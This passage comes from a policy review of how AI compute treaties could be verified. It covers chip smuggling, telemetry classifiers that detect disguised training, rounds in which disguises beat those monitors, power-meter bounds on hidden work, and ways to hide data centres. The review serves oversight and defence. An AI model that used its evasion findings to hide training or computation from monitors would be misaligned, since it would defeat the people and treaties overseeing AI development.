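Alternatively, skilled smugglers may exist and remain unseen. A security firm discovered 32 banned chips in the network of the state-owned company China Telecom because the software that monitors them was visible from outside the network. That kind of search would miss a more careful operator. On Epoch AI's median estimate, about 360,000 H100-equivalents reached China without appearing in any indictment or press investigation. Smugglers may have moved them with the same sort of false papers as the rest, or by a better-concealed route. As with the police files in the example of skilled and ordinary offenders, we cannot tell from the known cases whether more skilled smugglers are going undetected.

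The Super Micro case also makes the two explanations harder to separate. If the indictment is right, the defendants included a co-founder and a manager of the company whose auditors they deceived. They did not need to know anything about training AI models, but they were well placed to know how a server company checks its customers. The Volkswagen engineers had similar inside knowledge of the laboratory test. Such knowledge helps people get past a weak inspection, but it would have been much less useful to the Super Micro defendants if an auditor had switched the servers on.

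The licensing rule of November 2026 may produce better evidence, because it makes the easiest smuggling route harder. If smugglers did not need technical skill before, some may now develop it and others may give up. Random physical checks of exported chips would reveal more than further prosecutions, because they can find smuggling that no one suspected. Tax authorities use random audits for the same reason. The checks would require a reliable list of where each chip is supposed to be, which is one argument for chip registries and for chips that can report their location.

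## Experiments on recognising disguised AI training

An inspector can use a registry to find out where a chip is, but not what it is computing. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would restrict training but still let people run existing models, and both activities use the same chips in the same buildings. Inspectors could tell the two apart by reading the operator's code and data, but developers guard these as trade secrets. Researchers have therefore tried to recognise training from its physical effects on the hardware, and in 2026 some of them tested how well this works when the operator tries to hide the training.

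### The physical signature of training

When a model answers a request, data passes through its weights in one direction, which takes about two operations per weight for each token. Training adds a backward pass to work out how each weight contributed to the error, and this takes twice as many operations. The total is about six operations per weight for each token, which is where the six in the formula for the size of a training run comes from. For the same number of tokens, training uses about three times as much computation and energy as inference. A developer can't avoid the extra energy use by skipping the backward pass, because training requires it.

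An inspector can't apply this ratio directly because she doesn't know how many tokens a chip has processed, and training on one million tokens takes about as much work as answering requests that total three million. She can't reliably distinguish the two from a snapshot of the chip's activity either. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, measured how much arithmetic a type of H100 did for each byte of data it moved. They tried 286 ways of running models without training them, and 35% fell within the range typical of training.

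Changes over time are more revealing. Training repeats the same cycle of forward pass, backward pass and update thousands of times, whereas the load from inference depends on when requests arrive. If several chips train a model together, they also have to exchange updates, typically after every step. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* tested whether such patterns hold across different models. Its detector learned only from power readings from training Llama language models. It then rated training runs of Qwen, another language model family, as similar to the Llama runs, and rated inference and the training of an image-recognition model as less similar. BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary. The experiment used a single chip under controlled conditions, so it is evidence only that training has a recognisable signature when nobody disguises it.

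### From readings to a probability

Telemetry consists of readings that hardware reports about itself, and a workload classifier is a program that infers from such measurements whether chips are training a model, running one or doing other work. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses nine readings, taken once a second:

- how busy the processor and the memory are (two readings)
- how much memory is in use
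- power draw
- temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory (two readings)
- the data flowing into and out of the chip (two readings)

None of these measurements reveals the model's weights or training data, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the chip. An earlier method using more detailed counters increased running time by at least 1,200%.

The program cuts the readings into 30-second windows and calculates 166 numbers for each, such as the average power draw and how closely memory use resembles its level five seconds earlier. It passes these numbers to 400 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions that the program has derived from examples with known answers. It then averages the trees' results to get a probability, so if about 340 of the 400 point to training, the probability is roughly 0.85. The user decides how high the probability must be to raise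 a flag. A regulator looking for secret training might choose a low threshold and accept more false positives, meaning lawful activity flagged as a violation, while a cloud provider that doesn't want to accuse its customers would choose a higher one.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop part to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that were disguised. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 included scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. When tested on runs it had not learned from, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training.

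The classifier worked almost as well with five-second windows as with 30-second ones, so it could flag a run within seconds of its start. When trained on eight of the chip models, it was at least 99% accurate on the ninth, so an authority might not have to build a new classifier whenever Nvidia releases a new chip.

However, the 98.2% figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier would work against highly skilled actors. The figure covers disguised runs, but the classifier had been trained on other runs with the same kinds of disguise, and a skilled evader would look for a new kind.

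### Five rounds of monitor against evader

Rahman and Tajdari simulated this contest by playing both sides. In each of five rounds, they designed new disguises to defeat the current classifier and then retrained it on the results. They ended up with 20 families of disguise. To see how the classifier would handle one it had never met, they retrained it without any examples from a given family and tested it on that family alone. The ranges in the table run from the most to the least successful disguises of each round:

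| Round | Detected before retraining | Detected after retraining, with the family still unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, single chips | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5, evader has studied the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Once the classifier had examples of a family, it recognised that family every time, so new disguises worked only for a while. Over the first four rounds, the classifier also got better at handling unfamiliar disguises. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the contest favours the defender, especially when several chips train together, because the traffic between them is hard to disguise. This is encouraging because large training runs need many chips.

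The monitor did worse in the fifth round, in which the evader could now examine the workings of the round 4 classifier. The evader's best disguise escaped detection 94% of the time. Even after retraining on the other attacks from that round, the classifier recognised only 43% of the attacks in the hardest family.

The average detection rate across all 20 unseen families was 92%, but an evader who can test disguises in advance will choose the most effective one. A regulator who expects highly skilled opponents should therefore plan for a rate closer to 43%. Whether that is high enough depends on the rule. If 43% were the chance of catching and proving a whole project, the company in the earlier example, which stood to gain $100 million and risked a $300 million penalty, would face an expected penalty of $129 million and would still comply, but a treaty that had to stop every attempt would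 fail more than half the time.

Disguising training also slows it down. Rahman and Tajdari argue that this makes hiding it uneconomic at the scale of leading models, though they have not yet measured the cost to an evader with inside knowledge. The argument is strongest for companies, which would fall behind their rivals, but a government or a fanatic might pay more and wait longer.

All these results come from small experiments. The largest used eight chips in one machine, and eight H100s at peak speed would need about four years to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Rahman and Tajdari expect training across many machines to remain distinctive, but they didn't test this. They also tested only Nvidia chips, not those from Huawei, Google or other companies. They assumed that the readings were genuine, although an operator with full control of a machine could falsify them unless the hardware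 prevented it.

The two researchers made the evasion attempts themselves, using standard software and about 117 chip-hours of experiments in total. A state could assign a large team to the problem for a year. Rahman also works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty depends on distinguishing training from inference. The paper invites others to attack the classifier, and attempts by people with no stake in the treaty would be especially informative.

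### Why most flags would be wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose an authority monitors 100,000 jobs and one in 1,000 is hidden training. With the error rates above, and treating each job as a single test, the classifier flags 99 of the 100 hidden training jobs. It also flags 3.06% of the 99,900 lawful ones, which is 3,057. The share of flags that are correct is

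99 ÷ (99 + 3,057) ≈ 0.03.

In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 97% of flags were correct, but more than half of that data was training. If one job in 10,000 were hidden training, 0.3% of flags would be correct. If one job in 1,000 were, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for half of all flags to be correct, which is 30 times lower than the measured 3.06%. The rate in a commercial data centre could be higher than the measured rate, because such centres run many kinds of work that the experiments left out.

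A flag therefore only justifies another check. If a second check were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes on different jobs, about half of the jobs flagged twice would be hidden training. A third such check would raise the share to 97%. The later checks have to use other evidence, because the same classifier would probably repeat its mistakes.

The easiest follow-up is to discard jobs too small to matter and compare the rest with what the customer declared. The next step could be to measure power with a separate meter. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer plugged into a power meter. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the computer drew 68 to 80 watts outside the chip. With four families of disguise, it drew 180 to 230 watts outside the chip, which the chip's own sensors could not register. For the few jobs that still looked suspicious, an inspector could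 re-run the declared work to see whether it produced the same results, or visit the site and question the staff.

The published error rates describe 30-second windows, which makes long jobs harder to judge. A day contains 2,880 windows, so a lawful job would receive about 88 false flags a day on average. An authority would therefore have to judge a job by the share of its windows that looked like training. This would remove most false alarms if the errors were scattered at random, but it would help much less if they were concentrated in a few unusual jobs that looked like training all day.

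### Whether the evader knows the detector

Rahman and Tajdari call their fifth round "a disaster scenario for governance", equivalent to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. That description is reasonable for a domestic regulator, which could keep its classifier secret.

Under a treaty between rivals, an evader would normally have access to the classifier. A government would be unlikely to allow a foreign device to monitor its data centres without learning how it works, if only to make sure that it isn't used for spying and doesn't produce false accusations. Each side would therefore receive the classifier as part of the agreement. Relying on secrecy would also be risky, because a single leak could compromise every site at once. If the evader should be assumed to know the classifier, the 43% figure is the most important result of the experiments, and the 98.2%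 figure applies to a much easier problem.

A detector can still be useful when the evader knows how it works. The classifier still recognised 87% of the other family that the evader had designed with inside knowledge, and it could learn to recognise any attack that was discovered. But if the authority had to show each new version to the other side, the evader could respond again. Rahman and Tajdari leave open whether repeated rounds would make the classifier generally resistant or an informed evader would always find another way to avoid detection.

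One proposed answer is to publish the method and keep the sampling secret, much as cryptographers publish an encryption method and protect only the key. Everybody could examine the sensors and the algorithm, but only the inspectors would know which chips they would measure and when. They would draw a new random schedule for each audit, so a leaked schedule would compromise only that audit. The laboratory test that Volkswagen defeated had no secret, random schedule of this kind.

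Secret sampling works well against an operator who has to stop the hidden work whenever somebody is watching. If that work takes up 10% of a site's time, each random check has a 10% chance of landing on it, and 50 checks would find it with a probability of

1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 0.995.

Random sampling does little against a disguise that fools the classifier all the time, because the timing of the measurement makes no difference. The nine readings are also so easy to collect that an authority could take them continuously, so there would be no schedule to hide. Random sampling is therefore most useful for checks that are too demanding to run continuously, such as re-running declared work. Against a permanent disguise, inspectors would still need signals that are hard to fake even for someone who knows exactly what the inspectors measure.

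### Checks that don't rely on the chip's own readings

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, look for signals that an inspector can use even when neither the chip nor the computer around it is trustworthy. The inspector sends the chip a computing problem and times the answer, which arrives late if the chip is busy with something else. They built three timing tests for different parts of the chip and a fourth test that checks its memory.

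In the memory test, the inspector first stores 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100 chip, filling three-quarters of the standard version's memory. At unpredictable moments, she sends a request that the chip can only complete by reading that data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the response takes over a third of a second longer. In one trial, a model with 72 billion weights left too little space for the data, and the delay was clear.

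The memory test uses little extra power and barely slows other work, but few paying customers would accept losing most of a chip's memory. That test may be better suited to chips that an operator claims are idle. The timing tests use less memory but run continuously, which consumes power and noticeably slows lawful work.

These tests show that a chip is busy, but an inspector needs to know whether it is training a model. Monfared and colleagues tried the tests alongside language models that were answering requests, and a lawful service would cause the same kind of delay as secret training. They set no formal threshold for raising an alarm, so they have no false-positive rate to compare with Rahman and Tajdari's. They describe the measurements as indicators of use and do not claim that these would withstand every adversary.

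An inspector could also attach her own power meter to the cable outside the machine. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much hidden computation, of any kind, such a meter could rule out. The energy needed for one operation varies, so the same electricity use is compatible with very different amounts of computation. On an Nvidia A100, an operation took between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format the chip used.

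They express the answer as a fraction, β, which is the largest amount of hidden work the meter can't exclude, divided by the most declared work the machine could have done in the same time. Let h be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. Hidden work has to fit within the uncertainty about energy and within the machine's spare time, so β is the smaller of two limits. For an A100 whose declared number format the inspector has confirmed, their measurements give approximately

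β = min[ 2.14h + 0.26, 2 × (1 − h) ].

The first limit rises with h, because more declared work means more uncertainty about how much energy it should have used. The second falls, because a busier machine has less spare time. The second limit includes a factor of two because hidden work might use a number format that runs twice as fast. The limits meet at h = 0.42, where β is 1.16, so in the worst case the meter can't rule out that the machine did more hidden work than it could have done openly in the whole period. At h = 1 the machine has no time for hidden work, but the meter alone can't confirm that the declared work ran.

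The 1.16 is a cautious upper bound, because it assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheater at the same time. When Kimpson and colleagues tested real pairs of honest and dishonest runs with the same total energy, they managed to hide 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The true worst case for this setup lies between those figures. More information for the inspector lowers the upper bound, and each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it:

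| What the inspector knows or assumes | Upper bound on β |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work should use, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| Hidden work needs at least as much energy per operation as two realistic AI workloads | 0.071 |
| The machine was in use throughout, so its background power use was not at its lowest | 0.059 |

The second row requires the inspector to know the chip's clock speed, and she currently has no reliable way to learn it. Without it, re-running the work leaves the bound at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues also measured only individual A100s, using the chip's internal energy counter under laboratory conditions. An external meter would also record cooling and power losses, which would add uncertainty.

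The site described earlier has 1,000 chips and a monthly capacity of 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the same fractions held for a whole site, which Kimpson and colleagues have not established, a β of 0.41 would allow about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP of hidden work there each month, which is above the treaty's limit. With a β of 0.059, hidden work would take more than six months to reach the limit.

These results weaken one of Rahman and Tajdari's arguments. Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to become more important as classifiers improve, because no evader can avoid the energy used by the backward pass. This is true for a given amount of training done in a given way, but Kimpson and colleagues show that total energy leaves much doubt about what a machine did. The pattern of power use over time may contain more information than the total, but Kimpson and colleagues did not examine what it could reveal about the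 type of work.

### Training split between cloud providers

A developer who rents chips could divide a large training run among several accounts or cloud companies, so that no provider sees a run above the legal threshold. Banks face a similar problem when customers break up large payments to avoid reporting rules. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to link the parts of a divided run.

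Each provider would first compare a job's total computation, its speed and the data rate between its machines with a fixed limit for each. It would label the job "training" if it exceeded all three limits or the customer declared it as training, "potentially training" if it exceeded one or two, and "non-training" otherwise. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 for individual jobs, because many small jobs can add up to a large one. Providers would verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body. That body would add up the computation in each customer's possible training jobs, including jobs that ran one after another and jobs that exchanged a lot of data while running side by side. If the total exceeded the legal threshold, inspectors would investigate.

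This method doesn't depend on recognising a disguise. Seferis and Fist argue that an evader can add fake activity to a training run but can't remove the computation, speed and data exchange it needs. But the method produces many false positives. A customer who kept 1,000 H100s busy for 12 days at peak speed would pass 10^24 operations, whether the chips were training a model, answering requests or forecasting the weather. Seferis and Fist accept this because few companies can afford leading-edge training, so inspecting them all would be manageable. If lawful services of that size become common, a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's could help decide which customers to inspect first.

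Seferis and Fist argue for the proposal from stated assumptions and have not tested it on real jobs. They assume, for example, that providers know who their customers are, but the chip-smuggling cases give reason to doubt this. A developer with three convincing front companies would look to providers like three smaller customers.

In these experiments, the method also counts as successful if it makes a violator's training run take three years or more, because the leading models would have advanced by then. That criterion makes sense for a rule meant to keep track of the most advanced models, but not for a treaty that freezes development, because a prohibited model would still be prohibited after three years, and perhaps just as dangerous.

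Seferis and Fist write that their method would fail if training were spread over many sites that exchange almost no data. When they wrote, researchers had cut the necessary communication by a factor of about 500, but only for models with up to a billion weights on a few dozen chips. Seferis and Fist thought that training a leading model would be detectable even after a thousandfold reduction, because the remaining traffic would still be large and regular. Rahman has since argued that newer algorithms could allow leading models to be trained on scattered hardware, some of which might never appear in a cloud provider's reports.

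## Estimates of how much computing could stay hidden

Classifiers and power meters work only at sites that inspectors know about. An actor that can keep a whole data centre secret doesn't need to disguise what its chips are doing. How much that actor could achieve depends on how large a site can grow before somebody finds it, and on how much computing the prohibited model needs.

### Detection by size

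In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined sites with 100 to 100,000 H100-equivalents to find the size at which each search method stops working. In satellite images, data centres differ from other buildings mainly in their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Smaller sites can use the same cooling equipment as many ordinary buildings.

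The table also shows how long each site would need to reach the thresholds of the proposed treaty, the European Union and California, assuming each H100 runs at its peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. Real training runs usually take longer.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large cooling plant | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
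| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, unusual on a small building | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites that nobody tries to hide remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and are much harder to find below that. A site just under this size could pass the Californian threshold in about four months and the treaty's limit in little more than a day, so satellite searches alone can't enforce any of these thresholds.

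The 10,000 figure depends heavily on one experiment, in which Joshua Clymer built a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below. Four sites are too few to locate the limit precisely, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a greater effort, or an intelligence agency, might find smaller sites. False alarms are another problem. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but 3% of a million buildings is still 30,000. The number of candidates would be lower, because a 10 MW site would need tall arrays of cooling towers on the ground, which are rarer than the small rooftop units on some of these buildings.

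Aircraft can take much sharper pictures than satellites, but these also show only the outside of a building, and a government can refuse to let aircraft fly over its territory. Electricity records can help reveal a data centre because it draws a large, nearly constant load, but so do cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that no published study has measured how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training. The records also belong to utilities, which a hostile government could order not to cooperate.

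Inspectors could visit every candidate site if there were few enough. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. At ten visits a week, inspectors would need between eight months and two and a half years for the larger sites, but 19 to 58 years for all sites above 0.1 MW. The estimate covers only buildings already identified as data centres. The United States has millions of ordinary businesses, many of which use about as much electricity as a 0.1 MW site.

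All these figures are for sites whose operators don't try to hide them. If operators do try, Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They describe this range as very uncertain. More efficient chips will also make a given amount of computing easier to hide. Scher and Thiergart report that the number of operations chips perform per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continues, a 10 MW site will have the computing power of 100,000 H100s in about five years.

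### Subtracting the known chips from the total

Another way to limit the size of a secret project is to start from the number of chips that factories have made. If nearly all of them have known owners, only the remainder is available to an unknown one. Koopmanschap and Barten do this calculation with estimates from the research group Epoch AI:

| Step | Million chips |
|---|---|
| Leading AI chips produced | 20.2 |
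| Minus chips traced to a named company | 15.7 |
| Chips not traced to a named company | 4.5 |
| Part of the remainder attributed to China | 1.12 |
| Part of the remainder with other owners | 3.36 |

The other owners are a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

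The last step, from 4.5 million chips to one million, is a judgement. Somebody would have to find the owners of about 78% of the remaining chips, which the paper doesn't attempt. Finding the owners of only half would leave more than two million.

The 15.7 million is also an estimate rather than a count of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* acknowledges that it has no definitive breakdown of who owns the world's AI hardware. For the largest cloud companies, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's disclosures that its top four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. It then divides this revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates, with small adjustments for their capital spending. If the resulting total for named companies were 5% too high, the remainder would grow by almost 800,000 chips, nearly as many as the proposed limit. The data are also weaker for chips sold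 before 2023.

Even a perfect list of owners would not show where the chips are. Nvidia knew that Megaspeed had bought its chips, for example, but at first could not find about 50,000 of them. A government could also build a secret site with chips whose owner is known. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Under a treaty between the United States and China, the main worry would be that one country failed to declare part of a large and well-known stock. The subtraction doesn't address this, and is more informative about actors who would have to assemble a cluster from untraced chips.

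For those actors, an estimate of a million H100-equivalents is probably much too high, because the untraced chips are likely to belong to many different owners, most of them with nothing to hide. A single site with that much computing would need about 1,000 MW, a hundred times the power of the smallest site a satellite search can find. The total is more relevant to a project that uses many sites.

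### Tracking chips or tracking buildings

Scher and Thiergart would monitor both buildings and chips, but they prefer to rely on chips. Several sites with 5,000 H100s each could work together, and each would draw only about 6 MW, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. Scher and Thiergart think a government that already had the chips could probably hide such a site.

They also argue that monitoring buildings means monitoring too much. When they wrote, AI accounted for less than 20% of the electricity used by data centres, so most of the buildings on an inspector's list would contain no AI chips, and inspectors would still have to look for chips in each building they entered. Some buildings would house a government's classified networks, and few governments would want foreign inspectors there.

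The supply chain for advanced AI chips depends on a few companies. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only one makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. If an authority tracked every new chip into a monitored site, it would have to search for hidden hardware only when the agreement began, because the hidden stock could not grow after that.

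Other researchers put more weight on how conspicuous the largest sites are. Rahman writes that frontier-scale data centres use too much power and space to be hidden. Epoch AI finds such sites in the United States using public sources, including land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and pictures of cooling equipment, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes satellite images as an independent check on what companies publish. The images show that a large site exists more reliably than they show its capacity. TechSpot reported that estimates based on cooling equipment can be wrong by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn.

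Epoch AI's results suggest that chips are easier to trace than buildings. It has traced about 78% of the 20.2 million chips to a named company, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that the sites it has identified hold only 15% of them. (TechSpot described 15% as the share of computing in sites too obscure to find, probably misreading the same figure.) The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites and relied on public information.

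The better approach depends mainly on the rule and on who might break it. A company that wants to train the most advanced model needs a site that is very hard to miss, and Scher and Thiergart accept that watching data centres may be enough for domestic regulation. But a site far too small to stand out could reach a treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP.

Chip tracking depends on knowing where existing chips are when the agreement starts, and the smuggling estimates suggest that nobody does. Ansari warns that chip production is becoming less concentrated, which limits the time an authority has to set up a tracking system. A country with its own chip factories might also under-report their output unless inspectors could check the factories.

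### Training across many small sites

Rahman estimates that training dispersed over many small sites could cross existing compute thresholds, though it would cost more than training in one place. If he is right, a rule that only required developers to register large sites would miss some of the projects it was meant to cover.

The estimate comes from Rahman's simulator, which calculates how much efficiency such training would lose. He fitted the main losses to experiments on models with at most 16 billion weights, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times larger. Nobody has published a training run of this kind close to the larger thresholds. The largest in Rahman's review used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than half of the treaty's limit and about one two-hundredth of California's threshold. Rahman considers the general finding robust but says the precise values are very uncertain above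 10^26 FLOP. Real performance could be better or worse than his simulator predicts.

Some of his assumptions are generous to the violator. He assumes, for example, that it has enough good training data and is willing to train for up to two years. The two-year limit comes from the idea that a slow training run eventually loses to one that starts later with better technology and more money. The longest run worth doing is

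T = 1 ÷ (h + s + m),

where h, s and m are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending, measured as natural logarithms. Rahman uses current growth factors of 1.37, 3 and 3.5, which give

T = 1 ÷ (0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25) ≈ 0.38 years,

or about 4.5 months. He assumes that a treaty would slow the growth to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which raises T to 740 days.

A treaty that slowed progress would therefore make longer secret runs worthwhile, but the authority would also have more time to discover them. If the chance of detection were 20% a year, the authority would have an 8% chance of finding a 4.5-month run before it ended and a 36% chance of finding a 740-day run. Rahman notes that a violator worried about detection could choose a shorter run, and that even a six-month run would pass the thresholds in his simulations.

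He also rates how well six countermeasures would work:

| Countermeasure | Against private actors | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registering sites by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections (visits to suspected sites at short notice) | Medium | Medium | Low |
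| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four. He would not limit internet speeds, because the limits would have to apply to ordinary households too. The memory rule is his addition to the proposed treaty, which currently measures sites only by computing speed. In his simulator, the rule raises the cost of a dispersed run of 10^25 FLOP by about half. The project would also need about five times as many sites to get a model of the same quality, and each additional site is another place where somebody could notice the project.

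These ratings are Rahman's judgements, and nobody has tested the measures against a real project. He rates none of them "high" against states, but he expects combinations to do better, partly because a measure that forces a violator to buy more hardware or hire more people makes the others more effective.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

How quickly a fixed threshold or site limit weakens depends on how fast algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a model that takes C operations today will take

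C ÷ r^t

operations after t years. Researchers disagree about r. The first three rows below use estimates from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), with ranges that reflect statistical uncertainty. The fourth is the range of published estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026).

| Subject of the estimate | Reduction per year | Range | Time for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
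| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8–6.3 | 2.3 years |
| Training image-recognition models | 2.5 times | 1.4–8 | 2.5 years |
| Running models that answer graduate-level science questions | 3.2 times | 1.5–6.8 | 2 years |
| Reaching a given level of AI capability | No central estimate | 3–60 | 7 months to 2.1 years |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, so a factor of about three is a reasonable central estimate. Individual models vary widely around any average. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models trained with similar amounts of computing at different times and finds improvements of 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its capability scale, with a median of about 0.4.

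If the computing needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three each year, the proposed treaty's limits would become outdated quickly. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today, which the treaty would ban, would take 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years, the level below which the treaty would let anyone train freely. At a factor of 1.8, the same drop would take about eight years, and at a factor of 60, a little over one.

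Better algorithms and chips make computing easier to hide because they reduce the power a project needs. If algorithms improve by a factor of three a year and chips perform 1.6 times as many operations per watt, the power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 4.8 each year. A project that needs 10 MW today would need 1 MW in about 18 months and 0.1 MW in about three years. Satellite searches can usually find a 10 MW site, but a 0.1 MW site uses about as much electricity as an ordinary business. *The Closing Window* argues that if a single consumer graphics chip were eventually enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, rules based on computing power would probably become unworkable.

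Small projects may benefit less from algorithmic progress than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured improvement in efficiency may result from the growth of training runs. Researchers usually measure efficiency gains over time, but the computing used for notable models also grew about fourfold each year. If some new methods help mainly at large scale, their benefits look like steady progress even though a small project would gain little from them. In that case, a secret project with few chips could not count on a threefold improvement every year.

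The treaty is also meant to slow this progress by restricting research into algorithms. Rahman assumes a rate of 50% a year under the treaty, at which a hundredfold reduction would take more than 11 years. That would give the authority much more time, but nobody has tested whether a research ban would have this effect. The restriction would be hard to enforce on highly skilled actors because developing ideas takes far less equipment than a training run.

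Algorithmic progress is less of a problem for rules that cover only the most capable models of the day. Scher and Thiergart point out that actors with the most hardware can also use the better algorithms, so they are likely to stay ahead. A regulator enforcing such rules could therefore keep watching the largest developers.

Growing hardware stocks can also undermine an agreement. In Gan's model of a pause, computing power doubles every six months, which leaves progressively less time to respond to a cheater. After 18.9 months, deterrence costs more than the two countries gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling that cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These figures depend on the same illustrative payoffs as his other results, but they suggest that an agreement countries can enforce when they sign it may later become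 unenforceable.

### Who could hide enough computing

At the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, 10,000 of them would cost about $310 million and 100,000 about $3.1 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. Only states and rich companies could pay for that much hidden hardware. States can also keep out aircraft and inspectors, control the utilities, and use chips already in the country. In Gan's model, a country six months behind the leader but with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

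A company has the money but fewer ways to keep the purchase secret, because its suppliers and banks keep records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so documents from other suppliers could also reveal a hidden site. Rahman thinks purchases as large as his bigger examples, which run from millions to billions of dollars, would be easy to detect if a private firm in a market economy made them. A company that worked secretly for its government could avoid much of this scrutiny.

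Lone experts have little chance of hiding a large project because skill can't replace most of the hardware. With the 16 H100s that the proposed treaty would let anyone keep, an expert would need about two years at peak speed to reach 10^24 FLOP. However, skill becomes more valuable as algorithms improve, since somebody who understands the latest methods needs to buy and hide fewer chips. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after four years the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about nine days. Training would take longer if the improvements work mainly at large scale, or if the expert had no access to the latest methods.

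## Enforcement built into chips and data centres

An authority could depend less on searches and classifiers if it built some of the checking into the hardware. Chips could prove where they are, or stop working when a permit expires, and inspectors could attach their own devices to a data centre's cables. The designers of these systems want them to work even against somebody cleverer than the inspectors, who would have to break cryptography, send a signal faster than light or get past several unrelated checks at once. Most of these designs have not been built, but by December 2026 checking where chips are, one of the simplest, was close to becoming American law.

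### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four co-authors, looks for ways to check AI rules even against states determined to hide violations. It draws on existing research and 18 interviews with experts, and groups the main checks into six layers:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep traces of what they ran, for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that the other side doesn't trust |
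| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Physical sensors | Meters estimate how much work the chips did, and separate computers re-run parts of the declared work | The methods are unfinished, and the separate computers must be secure |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Accomplices may be few or loyal |
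| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence on suspected projects | Other countries can't easily check it |

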